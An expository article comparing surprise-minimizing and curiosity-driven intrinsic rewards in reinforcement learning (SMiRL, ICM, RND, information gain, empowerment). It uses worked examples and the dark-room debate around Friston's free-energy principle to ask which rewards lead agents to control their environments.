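# Surprise-minimizing and curiosity-driven reinforcement learning agents, and whether they learn to control their environments

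## The two kinds of reward and what counts as control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment, such as a video game, or a simulated robot body and the ground beneath it. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often a neural network that turns a state into a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game of Tetris. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes to increase the total reward.

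Usually a person designs the reward for a task, such as points in a game or distance to a goal, and researchers call this an extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, or from a model learned from that experience, and contains no task score. Many systems use a weighted sum of the two (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022, *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*), and either weight can be zero. If the extrinsic weight is zero, the agent learns only from the intrinsic reward.

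Some agents earn such a reward when their experience is predictable, and others earn it when their experience is new, hard to predict or informative. These two ideas seem to contradict each other, but both have produced agents that play some video games well without ever seeing the score. It is less obvious which idea leads an agent to act on its surroundings and keep them in order, and which leads it only to watch or avoid them.

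### Surprise and entropy

The surprise of an event is −log p, where p is the probability a model assigned to the event. Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, and a six on a fair die has about 2.6 bits. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten and the model's probabilities match, heads has a surprise of 0.15 bits and tails has 3.3 bits.

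Entropy is average surprise under the true distribution, and it measures how unpredictable something is. The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the die 2.6 bits and the bent coin about 0.47 bits. A model that wrongly assigns equal odds to the bent coin's two sides has an average surprise of 1 bit. A wrong model's average surprise is always higher than the entropy. Entropy can also be calculated for an agent's state distribution, which is how often its policy visits each state. An agent that keeps returning to a few states has a low-entropy distribution.

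Surprise is often confused with novelty in the literature. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) defines novelty as not having come up before, and surprise as the failure of an expectation. A brother who turns up unannounced on a foreign street is surprising but not novel. Some authors also use "Bayesian surprise" for a change in beliefs, which is called information gain below.

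### Four rewards

**Surprise minimization** rewards the agent for reaching states that its model finds likely:

r = log p(s)

Here p is the agent's estimate of its own state distribution. The best-known version is SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), from Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019). After each action, the algorithm rewards the agent with the log probability of the new state under a distribution fitted to the episode's earlier states, then refits the distribution to include the new state. The policy receives the distribution's parameters along with the state, because the agent's actions change both. Average surprise is an upper bound on the entropy of the agent's states, so reducing surprise lowers that bound. Similarly, a homeowner who repairs the roof has an unusual day, but many ordinary days follow because the living room stays dry.

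**Prediction-error reward** pays for a bad forecast:

r = ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²

Here s′ is the next state and ŝ′ is the agent's forecast of it from the current state and action. A child who presses the buttons on an unfamiliar machine to see what happens is seeking this kind of reward. The reward is closely related to surprise. If the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width around ŝ′, the surprise at s′ is half the squared error plus a constant. In practice, the error between raw images is a poor guide, so many systems compare learned features instead. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns its features by predicting which action led from one state to the next. Yuan (2022) explains in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that this training does not encourage the features to encode anything that the agent's actions do not affect.

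**Novelty reward** pays for states the agent has seldom visited:

r = 1/√N(s)

N(s) is the number of visits to state s. The first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 1/2 and the hundredth earns 1/10. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so counting fails for them and researchers use substitutes. One is random network distillation (RND), which trains a network to copy the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar images, so its error serves as a novelty score, even though RND doesn't predict anything about the future.

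**Information gain** pays for a change in the agent's beliefs:

r = D_KL( p(θ | h, s, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | h) )

The symbol θ stands for the possible rules of the environment, h for the history so far, and D_KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose a drawer holds one fair coin and one with two heads, and someone draws a coin without looking. If a toss lands tails, the coin must be the fair one, and the information gain is 1 bit. If it lands heads, the odds become two to one for the two-headed coin, a gain of 0.08 bits. Once the coin is known to be fair, every further toss still carries 1 bit of surprise but no information gain.

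Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, distinguish this kind of information, which is about the rules of the world, from information about the world's present state. Learning that the neighbour's cat comes home at six is an example of the first kind, and looking out of the window to see where the cat is now is an example of the second. The difference matters over long training because an agent can finish learning the rules, but the cat keeps moving, so there is always more to find out about where it is.

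Exact information gain requires a probability distribution over all possible models, which is expensive to maintain for a neural network. **Learning progress**, the fall in prediction error as the model trains, is a practical stand-in:

r = error before the update − error after it

A piano student following this reward would practise the piece on which her mistakes are falling fastest, rather than one she has mastered or one that is beyond her. Aubret and colleagues explain that the ideal reward would compare how well the true rules predict an observation with how well the agent's current model does. The true rules are unknown, so a later model takes their place because it has more data and is closer to them. Achiam and Sastry, in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), derived both surprise and learning progress as approximations to this gap between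 the learned model and the truth. Surprise leaves the true rules out of the comparison, which is harmless only in a deterministic world.

Hou, An and Du (2025) propose a more recent version in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. They train a second network to estimate the error the previous model would have made, and reward the agent for the difference between that estimate and the current error. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise and the model, they prove that this reward is never smaller than a fixed multiple of the information gain and that the two reach zero together. Because the bound is one-sided, a large reward does not guarantee that the agent learned a lot.

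### Why the opposites are less opposite than they look

Curiosity is the family name for the other three rewards. In most actual systems, it differs from surprise minimization in two ways besides sign, though the two look like one quantity with its sign reversed.

One difference between the two kinds of reward is what the agent's model describes. SMiRL models which states occur, while ICM and most information-gain methods model how states follow from actions. A working clock with a twelve-hour dial shows the difference. Anyone who knows the rule can predict the next position of the hands perfectly, so the prediction error is zero and an agent rewarded for it has nothing to gain from the clock. But the hands pass through 720 different minute positions, and the entropy of that distribution is about 9.5 bits, so a surprise-minimizing agent has a reason to stop the clock.

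The two kinds of reward also differ in how much past experience they take into account. SMiRL starts a fresh state distribution in every episode, whereas most curiosity rewards measure novelty or error against everything the agent has encountered in training. An agent can therefore do well on both by reaching unfamiliar states in each new episode and then staying in them. Berseth and colleagues accordingly describe the two approaches as complementary. The distinction is not absolute, because some novelty methods also keep a memory that they erase at the start of each episode.

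The two rewards are exact opposites only if they use the same kind of model over the same window of experience. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) built such a pair in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. One agent's reward is log p(s) and the other's is −log p(s), where p(s) comes from the same kind of within-episode distribution for both.

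How much an agent must do to earn either reward depends on its environment. Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable if disruptive events raise its entropy even when the agent does nothing purposeful. In Tetris, pieces keep falling and the board fills up unless the player clears it, so an agent rewarded for sameness has to work, while one rewarded for variety can let the board fill. In a static maze, where nothing changes until the agent moves, only the agent rewarded for variety has to act. In a partially observed environment, the agent sees only part of the true state and must infer the rest, so it can keep its observations steady by looking away from whatever is moving.

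### Noise, ignorance and two ways to fail

More data can remove some uncertainty, which statisticians call epistemic. The rest is irreducible, or aleatoric, like uncertainty about the next toss of a coin already known to be fair. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, split the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts: noise in the world, systematic bias in the model, and variance from the model's limited data. A curious agent ought to look for the variance, since experience shrinks it, but the agent observes only the sum of all three.

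A curious agent rewarded for its prediction errors keeps watching random noise, even though it can learn nothing from it. This is called the noisy-TV problem. Each new frame of static on a screen produces a large prediction error, so the reward never fades.

Surprise minimization has a matching failure, called the dark-room problem, in which the agent settles where nothing happens and so neither learns anything nor changes its environment. An empty, unlit room gives the same observation at every step, so the agent's model soon predicts it almost perfectly.

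### Two lineages

Curious agents go back to Jürgen Schmidhuber. His first design, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, rewarded the agent in proportion to the prediction errors of a learned world model. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out that such an agent will fixate on the inherently unpredictable parts of its environment, which is now called the noisy-TV problem. He proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead, an approach now called learning progress. Prediction error nonetheless returned as a reward with ICM in 2017, in part because it takes little compute to calculate for large neural networks.

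The idea of surprise minimization comes from neuroscience. The free-energy principle of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, holds that living things persist by keeping their states within bounds, which means keeping their long-term average surprise low. Free energy is a computable upper bound on that surprise. According to Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, an organism can lower surprise by improving its predictions or by acting so that its sensations match them. The second way makes the principle a candidate theory of control. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, argue that the principle does not send animals into dark rooms, where little would surprise them, because evolution has given them expectations of a richer environment.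 SMiRL also minimizes surprise, but in its standard form the agent's expectations come only from the states it has visited.

### Measuring control apart from the reward

Environmental control means lasting effects of the agent's actions on things outside itself. Reward can't be used to measure it, because an agent can earn high reward without having such effects. A surprise-minimizing agent can score equally well by calming a chaotic room or by leaving it, and a curious agent can score well by causing changes or by watching changes it didn't cause.

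The most direct alternative is to count the objects the agent has stopped or removed. Rhinehart and colleagues built their tests around such counts. In one test, the agent sees only a small patch of a two-room world and can "tag" drifting particles to freeze them permanently, and its score is the fraction frozen. In another, the researchers count the monsters the agent has shot, and in a third they measure the share of time it holds a bouncing box captive. They separately record how often these objects are in view, to distinguish an agent that controls them from one that only watches them. For scale, they compare each agent with a policy that acts at random and with an "oracle" that has information hidden from the others.

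Counts include only the interventions that the designer thought of. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore also compute, for the particles and the box, the entropy of the objects' true positions, taken from the simulator rather than the agent's model. A box pinned against a wall counts as captured even while it rattles between the wall and the agent, but its positions vary more than a frozen box's, so their entropy is higher.

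An agent's difference from a random policy can also be a measure in itself. Hugessen and colleagues take the entropy of an agent's state distribution, subtract that of a random agent, and divide the result by the random agent's entropy. They argue that a large gap in either direction is a sign of control, because a random agent cannot respond to what it sees. Berseth and colleagues use a similar gap to judge how unstable an environment is. In Tetris, their surprise-minimizing agent ended 11.9 units of entropy below random play, and the novelty-seeking RND agent ended only 1.5 above it. Random play was therefore already nearly as disordered as novelty seeking. In the Atari game Berzerk, the figures were 2.9 below and 17.2 above.

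The weakness of this measure is that the state usually includes the agent's own position. An agent that moves through a static maze greatly increases its state entropy and controls what it experiences, but it doesn't change the maze.

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it later observes. It is the largest possible mutual information, in bits, between the agent's actions and its later observations. A person facing four doors that reliably lead to four different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, but zero if all four doors open onto the same corridor. Empowerment is hard to estimate in large environments. It also measures a capacity that the agent may never use. A person with a hand on a light switch has one bit of empowerment even if they never flip it. And because empowerment counts only effects that the agent later observes, it can miss effects on things out of view.

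Game scores are the easiest evidence of control to collect, but also the weakest. Hugessen and colleagues use them as a sign of skilful behaviour, citing earlier work in which entropy control coincided with task reward in some environments. How closely score and control match depends on the game. In Tetris they largely coincide, because clearing rows puts the board in order. In TakeCover, a scenario built on the shooter game Doom, the score depends on how much damage the agent takes from enemies' fireballs, so an agent can do well by dodging them without affecting the enemies.

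## What an ideal agent would do under each reward

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. In simple environments, researchers can work out the optimal policy without training an agent, to see which behaviour the reward favours. A trained agent may never find that behaviour, but knowing it lets researchers tell whether a failure comes from the reward or from the learning.

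### Why rewarding likely states lowers entropy

Let d(s) be the share of time a policy spends in state s, and p(s) the probability that the agent's model gives to that state. The agent's average surprise splits into two parts:

−Σ d(s) log p(s) = H(d) + D_KL(d ‖ p)

Adding and subtracting Σ d(s) log d(s) on the left splits average surprise into two parts. The first, H(d), is the entropy of the true state distribution. The second is the divergence between that distribution and the model, which is never negative. Average surprise is therefore at least as large as the entropy, and the two are equal only when the model matches the true distribution. For the bent coin and the model with equal odds, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

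This upper bound on a surprise-minimizing agent's entropy falls as the agent earns more reward. The bound is loose early in an episode, when the model has little data.

The bound can also stay loose if the model is too simple. In many of their environments, Berseth and colleagues model each part of the state as independent of the rest. Suppose two lights always flash together and are on half the time. Their joint entropy is 1 bit, but a model that treats them as independent has an average surprise of 2 bits. The average would also be 2 bits if the lights were unsynchronized, so an agent with this model could reduce its surprise by switching off either light, but not by synchronizing them.

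The inequality is useful only for agents that minimize surprise. If a minimizer's average surprise is 5 bits, its state entropy is at most 5 bits. An agent rewarded with −log p(s) raises this upper bound, which doesn't guarantee high entropy. Its surprise might be high because it visits varied states or because its model is bad.

### Noise within a room and variety between rooms

Many agents see only observations, such as camera images, and the same state can produce different images. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) analyzes what happens when such an agent maximizes or minimizes the entropy of its observations. The analysis assumes that each observation can come from only one state.

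Let h(s) be the noise of state s, meaning the entropy of the observations it produces. The probability of seeing observation o in state s is d(s) × p(o|s), and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The surprise of the observation is therefore −log d(s) − log p(o|s). Averaging over everything the agent sees gives

H(observations) = Σ d(s) h(s) + H(d)

The first term is the average noise of the states the agent visits, and the second is the variety of those states. An explorer should increase variety, but an agent can maximize the total by increasing either term.

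Now suppose the agent can choose how to divide its time among the rooms. Moving a little time from room j to room i changes the total in proportion to (h_i − log d_i) − (h_j − log d_j). At the maximum, no such move increases the total, so h_i − log d_i must be the same for every room. The agent therefore spends time in room i in proportion to exp(h_i).

For example, suppose a house has three rooms that look different from each other but never change, and a fourth with a television that produces 3 nats of noise. (A nat is the unit of entropy using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1 for each room without noise, the agent spends 20.1/23.1, or 87%, of its time with the television and 4.3% in each of the other rooms. Intuitively, 3 nats is about the entropy of 20 equally likely pictures, so the house has the equivalent of about 23 pictures,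 and the agent maximizes entropy by seeing each of them equally often.

This policy earns 3.14 nats. Never leaving the television earns 3.00, and dividing time equally among the four rooms, which explores best, earns only 2.14. With 10 nats of noise, still far less than real television static, the optimal share of time at the television rises to 99.99%.

Fickinger and colleagues use this result to explain why the novelty-seeking RND agent gets stuck at noisy screens. Their explanation treats RND as maximizing observation entropy exactly, but RND's reward fades as images become familiar, so the formula describes an idealized version of the agent.

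With the sign reversed, the minimizer earns the most reward when both terms are small. It can bring the variety term to zero by staying in one room, and the noise term to its minimum by choosing the quietest room. In the four-room house, it stays in one of the three quiet rooms forever, and the two terms sum to zero. Splitting its time equally between two quiet rooms would raise the sum to log 2, or 0.69 nats.

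This looks like a proof that surprise minimizers hide, but it depends on the assumption that each room's noise is fixed. If the television has an off switch, the room with the television off counts as a fifth state, with no noise. The minimizer is then indifferent between switching the television off and walking out. If every other room is noisy too, or the doors are locked, it uses the switch. (The same paper proves that two policies with opposed rewards, taking turns in one body, can cover an environment under certain assumptions.)

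The split also changes when different states can look alike. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, prove that the state entropy is then at least the observation entropy minus the average noise. The difference is the uncertainty about the state that remains after seeing the observation:

H(d) = H(observations) − average noise + H(state | observation)

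If the observations of an agent that seeks variety vary by more than their noise can explain, its states must vary too. A surprise-minimizing agent has no matching guarantee, because the last term can be large while its observations never change. If every state produces the same observation, the agent earns a perfect score whatever happens in the world.

Zamboni and colleagues also suggest a correction for agents that seek variety. If the designer knows how noisy the sensors are in each state, they can subtract that noise from the reward. In the four-room house, this removes the television's advantage and leaves only H(d), which is largest when the agent spends 25% of its time in each room.

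### A lamp with a switch

An example illustrates how the rewards differ when the agent can change its surroundings. A lamp shows one of eight colours at random at each step of a 100-step episode. Its switch is five steps away, and the lamp stays dark once it is switched off. The state includes only the lamp, so the agent's position adds no surprise. If the model matches the episode's mix of colours and darkness, the bound is tight and the total surprise is 100 times the entropy of that mix.

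An ideal surprise minimizer that sees the full state turns the lamp off. If it leaves the lamp on, each colour has probability 1/8, so each step adds 3 bits of surprise, for a total of 300 bits over 100 steps. If it walks to the switch, the lamp is lit for 5 steps and dark for 95. The uncertainty about whether the lamp is lit then averages 0.286 bits per step, and the uncertainty about its colour adds 5% of 3 bits, or 0.15. The total is 100 × 0.436, or about 44 bits.

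A minimizer that counts only what it sees has an easier option, which is to turn and face a blank wall after one step. It then sees one colour followed by 99 identical views. The entropy of this mix is 0.111 bits per view, or about 11 bits in total. The lamp, now out of view, still produces 300 bits of entropy.

In practice the agent has to learn its model during the episode. Suppose it starts with equal odds on nine possibilities, the eight colours and darkness (or the wall), and adds one to the count for whatever it observes at each step. The three totals become roughly 313 bits for leaving the lamp on, 70 for walking to the switch and 45 for turning away. The order doesn't change, but the advantage of turning away shrinks.

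The distance to the switch also matters. Under the original assumptions, a full-state minimizer should walk to any switch up to about 71 steps away. If the switch is 80 steps away, walking there produces 312 bits of surprise, which is more than leaving the lamp on, because darkness is itself surprising after 80 colourful steps. Whether this reward leads to control therefore depends on how much time the agent has left after turning off the lamp.

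The curious agents have less reason to touch the switch. Each colour of a fair lamp has a surprise of 3 bits however long the agent watches, so an agent rewarded for prediction error receives a reward of 3 bits at every step and never turns the lamp off. It also leaves the lamp on if the reward is squared error. If a list of eight numbers represents the colour, with a 1 for the colour shown and 0 elsewhere, the best forecast is 1/8 for each, and its squared error is 7/8 at every step.

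A novelty reward of 1/√N fades slowly. Each colour comes up about 12 times in the episode, so the reward falls from 1 at the first look to about 0.28 at the hundredth. Watching the lamp earns about 45 in total, while switching it off and sitting in the dark earns about 23, so the novelty seeker also leaves the lamp on.

Information gain depends on what the agent doesn't know. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives the expected gain as the average divergence between each hypothesis's forecast and the agent's overall forecast, weighted by how plausible each hypothesis is. If the agent already knows that the lamp is fair, all its hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the next colour, so it expects to gain no information by watching. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) prove in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that an ideal agent of this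 kind does not treat noise as information.

Suppose instead that the agent doesn't know how often each colour appears and begins by treating every set of frequencies as equally plausible. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) includes an exact formula for the gain in this case and a simple upper bound. For m colours and n earlier looks, the bound in nats is

expected gain ≤ (m − 1) / (n + m + 1)

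The exact formula gives 0.52 bits for the first look and, if the colours have come up about equally often, 0.047 bits for the hundredth. The lamp is still random, but watching it now earns very little, and the agent would earn more by learning almost anything else. For example, if it thought the switch was equally likely to work or not, pressing it would earn 1 bit. After pressing it, the agent would have no reason to leave the lamp off.

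Learning progress declines in a similar way. If it is measured as the drop in surprise at the colour just seen, from before the model updates to after, the first look earns 0.83 bits and the hundredth about 0.09. This overstates the information gain, partly because the agent tests its updated model on the same observation it has just learned from. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) takes information gain as the theoretical ideal, because it brings the agent's beliefs to the true rules fastest, and tests how closely rewards that are easier to compute can approximate it. According to the same paper, rewarding learning progress produces good exploration but is not always possible, because it requires the model's error on something the model has already seen. That error generally can't be obtained from the prediction errors of a model that learns in context, which learns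 from the history in its input without changing its weights.

These figures measure information about the lamp's rules. An agent rewarded for learning the lamp's current colour would gain 3 bits from every look, so it would watch the lamp as consistently as the prediction-error agent.

Under an empowerment reward, the ideal agent walks to the switch and stays there, because having the choice is worth 1 bit whether or not the agent uses it.

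| Reward | Best behaviour | Lamp at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise minimization, full state | Walks to the switch and uses it | Off |
| Surprise minimization, observations only | Turns away | On |
| Prediction error | Watches throughout | On |
| Novelty | Watches throughout, for a fading reward | On |
| Information gain about the rules | Watches until something else teaches more | Either |
| Empowerment | Stays within reach of the switch | Either |

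Of the agents in the table, only the minimizer that cannot escape the lamp by looking elsewhere has a lasting reason to turn it off. The example favours this agent because the lamp is disorderly from the start. If the lamp were off until someone pressed the switch, the minimizer would do nothing, and the prediction-error agent would walk over and turn it on.

### The alarm environment

In the lamp example, the curious agents lose little by watching, because there is hardly anything else to learn. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, designed an environment in which pursuing a reward can cost the agent something it could have known. A machine has an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes:

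- Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays off.
- Play keeps the display on but does not reveal the answer. The agent's buttons choose the digit on the display, and its colour is random.

The agent can hear the alarm in both modes but cannot affect it. The agent already knows exactly how the display works, so there is nothing to learn from it. For rewards that depend on beliefs, Viteri and colleagues assume a 1/2 chance that the alarm never rings, a 1/4 chance that it rings at the first opportunity, a 1/8 chance that it rings at the second, and so on.

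One choice is at least as informative as another if an agent could use the record from the first to fake the record from the second. By this test, inspecting is strictly more informative than playing. An agent that inspected can fake the record of one that played by copying the alarm signals it heard and making up the digits and colours from the known rule. An agent that played cannot do the reverse, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent. The agent can only guess the answer that inspection would have given, and in the worst case even the best guess is wrong half the time.

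**Count-based novelty** leads the agent to play. After inspection, nearly every observation is a zero, so the count for zero grows and the reward shrinks. In play mode, the display spreads the agent's observations over more labels. Over 100 steps, inspection earns at most 20.6, while playing and always pressing the same button earns at least 25.2. Viteri and colleagues prove that every optimal policy skips inspection whenever the agent is rewarded over 64 steps or more.

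**Prediction error** leads to the same choice. The two versions tested are ones that *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2016) defined for ideal agents: the surprise −log₂ q and a bounded alternative, −q, where q is the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. At startup, inspection and play both have an expected surprise of 2 bits, although inspection gives an answer and play gives a meaningless random label. After that, the random colour in play mode produces 1 bit of surprise each time the display updates, while the blank display after inspection produces none.

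The agent also earns more reward if it doesn't know the answer. At the first alarm signal, an agent that played expects 0.81 bits of surprise, compared with an average of 0.5 bits for an agent that inspected, because it knows less about what is coming. The agent prefers to play however much weight it gives to later rewards.

An agent rewarded for **empowerment** also prefers to play, because the live display lets it choose a digit, which is 1 bit of influence whenever the display is about to update. After inspecting, it can't influence anything it observes. Its average reward is half a bit per step for playing and zero for inspecting, so it gives up knowledge to keep control of a display that has no other use.

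An agent rewarded for **information gain** usually avoids the mistake. If it has a fixed number of steps, or gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones, it inspects, because inspection gives it a bit of information immediately. The exception is an agent that adds up its gains over unlimited time with no discount. The uncertainty about the alarm starts at 2 bits, and an agent that plays eventually collects all of it by waiting. Both choices then earn exactly 2 bits, so the agent may choose either, including the less informative one.

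An ideal agent's choice also depends on how the reward measures a change in beliefs. In a second environment, one action reveals four unknown bits at once. Another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Under information gain, the first action earns 4 bits and the second at most 3. But if the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the first action earns 1.875 and the second earns 1 for each bit, or up to 3 in total. An agent that discounts later rewards only lightly therefore chooses the second action and learns less, because three small changes in its beliefs earn more than one large change.

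Viteri and colleagues prove that a strictly more informative policy always has higher total information gain if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. They also construct a score that ranks policies this way for any set of possible worlds, but they prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy, even in a class of just two simple worlds. The paper comes with computer-checked proofs.

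Surprise minimization is not among the rewards they test, but reversing the sign of their prediction-error calculation shows what a surprise-minimizing agent would do. Inspection is never more surprising than play and is less surprising whenever the display updates, so the agent would inspect. It would choose inspection because the display goes blank, not because inspection is more informative. If inspection left the display on and play turned it off, the agent's preference could reverse.

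The same caution applies to the failures of the other rewards. The alarm environment is a counterexample, built so that the agent loses its entertainment if it makes the informative choice. It proves that these rewards can favour ignorance, but it doesn't show how often they do.

In a separate study, Viteri and colleagues calculated policies exactly, instead of training them, for 22 small sets of possible worlds. For each set, they took six three-step reference policies and tested whether a five-step policy could reproduce all six records with at most 2% error. Policies optimal for information gain succeeded in 8 of the 22 cases, count-based policies in 5 and random actions in 4. Two objectives that aimed directly at reproducing such records succeeded in 14 and 16. In this study, then, policies optimal for information gain often failed to collect evidence that another objective would have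 collected.

### When information is worth having

These comparisons don't measure whether the information is useful. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) addresses this for agents that also have a task. For an ideal learner that plans its own exploration, the paper divides the value of the learner's situation into two parts. The value of information is how much more reward the agent can expect because of what it has learned. The value of opportunity is what its present position would be worth if it had learned nothing.

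A prediction-error reward is meant to stand for the value of information, which is zero in front of a television showing random noise. Surprise minimization does not indicate the value of information. Lidayan and colleagues interpret it as a signal that unpredictable places offer poor opportunities. This signal is useful near an icy cliff, but in a safe maze it keeps the agent away from places it should explore.

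The analysis also shows that information gain is harder to exploit, because each reward is a drop in the agent's uncertainty and the total can't exceed the uncertainty it started with. In the alarm environment, that limit was 2 bits. A prediction-error agent's total reward has no such limit, and a surprise minimizer can collect its best reward for as long as it sits still.

Lidayan and colleagues prove a general result about rewards added to a task. If the added reward is the change in a running score that has a maximum and never falls during training, the best policy for the combined reward eventually becomes almost as good at the task as the best policy without the addition.

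They illustrate this with Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. When they rewarded the car for its current distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. When they rewarded only increases in its greatest distance so far, smoothed over training, it learned to reach the goal faster than without any added reward.

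### From optimal policies to trained agents

Trained agents can miss an optimal policy because they never come across it. As Berseth and colleagues note, standard reinforcement learning algorithms reach policies that are only locally optimal, meaning that small changes do not improve them. In the lamp example, a full-state minimizer that walks four of the five steps and turns back still accumulates 300 bits of surprise, the same as if it had never moved. Until it reaches the switch, its reward does not indicate which way to go. If it picks one of four directions at random at each step and only one route leads there, the chance of walking straight to the switch is 1 in 1,024.

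Training can also produce better behaviour than the theory predicts. The prediction-error agent in the calculations sees every detail of the noise, but a trained agent may use features that omit much of it. An agent that watches a noisy screen early in training may also learn to do other things before its behaviour settles. Viteri and colleagues make no claim about training performance because their comparison covers only the evidence that the selected policy collects, and a learning algorithm may have gathered more before reaching that policy.

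When several policies are optimal, the reward alone does not determine which one an agent will learn. The minimizer in the four-room house earns the same reward in any of the quiet rooms, or by switching the television off if it can. A trained agent will probably settle on whichever option it finds first, which depends on where it starts, how it explores and how far away the switch is.

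## Whether avoiding surprise means hiding in a dark room

In the four-room house, the ideal surprise minimizer chose a quiet room and never left. Critics of Friston's free-energy principle had raised the same prospect years before SMiRL, as an objection to a theory about animals. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If animals act to minimize surprise, they should seek out the least surprising place they can find and stay there.
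2. The least surprising place is a dark, silent, empty room, because each moment there is like the last.
3. Animals do not look for such rooms and stay in them.
4. Therefore, animals do not act to minimize surprise.

If prediction error is all that matters to an agent, neither hunger nor a predictable death gives it a reason to leave the dark room. The psychologists Sun and Firestone (2020) point out in *The Dark Room Problem* that hunger is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein's forecast for someone lying in the room: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

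### Surprise relative to a model

Friston, Thornton and Clark wrote their 2012 paper as a conversation, in which Friston rejects the second premise. He distinguishes H(s), the entropy of the sensations, from H(s | m), their average surprise to a creature with model m. The model includes the creature's body and instincts as well as its beliefs. A dark room has low H(s), but H(s | m) is high for a creature whose model leads it to expect light and food. Animals that have evolved to live in caves do stay in the dark.

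For example, suppose an animal expects darkness 1% of the time and otherwise expects to see one of eight equally likely outdoor scenes. Each moment in the dark carries 6.6 bits of surprise, and each outdoor scene carries 3.0 bits. The animal therefore leaves the dark room, even though the outdoors is more varied.

This works only if the animal's expectations stay fixed. Suppose instead that the animal bases them on 100 past observations, 1 dark and 99 outdoors, and adds each new observation to the count. If someone shuts it in the room for 12 steps, darkness becomes more likely than any single outdoor scene. After 100 steps, another moment in the dark has a surprise of about 1 bit, while an outdoor scene has about 4. If the door then opens, the animal stays in the room. Schwartenbeck and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the creature's expectations about its goals are fixed, regardless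 of what it senses.

Thornton objects in the dialogue that the answer now depends entirely on the model. He imagines four camera robots in a football stadium that all minimize surprise but assign probabilities differently. Each sees a pink blob in the corner of its image. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline. Another assigns blobs a high probability and does nothing. A third assigns plain colour a low probability and wanders until it finds a tartan flag to look at. The fourth recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. The same rule produces four different behaviours, none of which deals with the elephant.

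Friston replies that evolution or a designer would select the robot with the lowest average free energy in that stadium. Clark doubts that this settles the matter, because many species live in the same wood and each copes in its own way. Friston accepts that the claim that creatures minimize surprise is a tautology on its own, since the least surprising states for a creature are the ones it is most often in. He compares it to natural selection and argues that the free-energy principle is useful because it explains how creatures stay in those states.

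### Can the theory explain anything at all?

Sun and Firestone develop Thornton's worry. They argue that if people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't linger in them, a similar prediction can explain any behaviour. People would give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds, and dance because they predict they won't stand still. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky answered that such claims are either false or so flexible that they explain nothing.

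They also ask why a wrong prediction should lead to action. A thirsty person who predicts that she is drinking can correct the error by finding water or dropping the prediction, and dropping it is usually easier. Making the prediction impossible to revise doesn't solve the problem, because people who are fasting or on hunger strike seem to revise it.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that some optimistic expectations are deeply built in. The body expects adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and this expectation drives the search for food. Whether a person acts to fulfill an expectation or revises it depends on precision, the confidence attached to each expectation. In a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily has higher precision than the bodily one. They say the theory is testable because, once researchers specify an organism, its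 surroundings and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error.

In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room. The room now meets every bodily expectation, but people would still want to leave. A defender could add expectations about seeing friends and going on hikes, but the expectations would then match the person's desires, which the theory was meant to do without. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which defends Friston's original answer, also rejects the appeal to optimism, because an animal suited to darkness would follow the same rule by staying in the room, which is not optimistic.

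Pessimistic predictions are harder to explain if predictions cause the actions that fulfil them. Someone who predicts that she will drink too much tonight may ask her friends to stop her, but on this view her prediction should make her drink more. Precision doesn't obviously explain this, because she may be very confident in her prediction.

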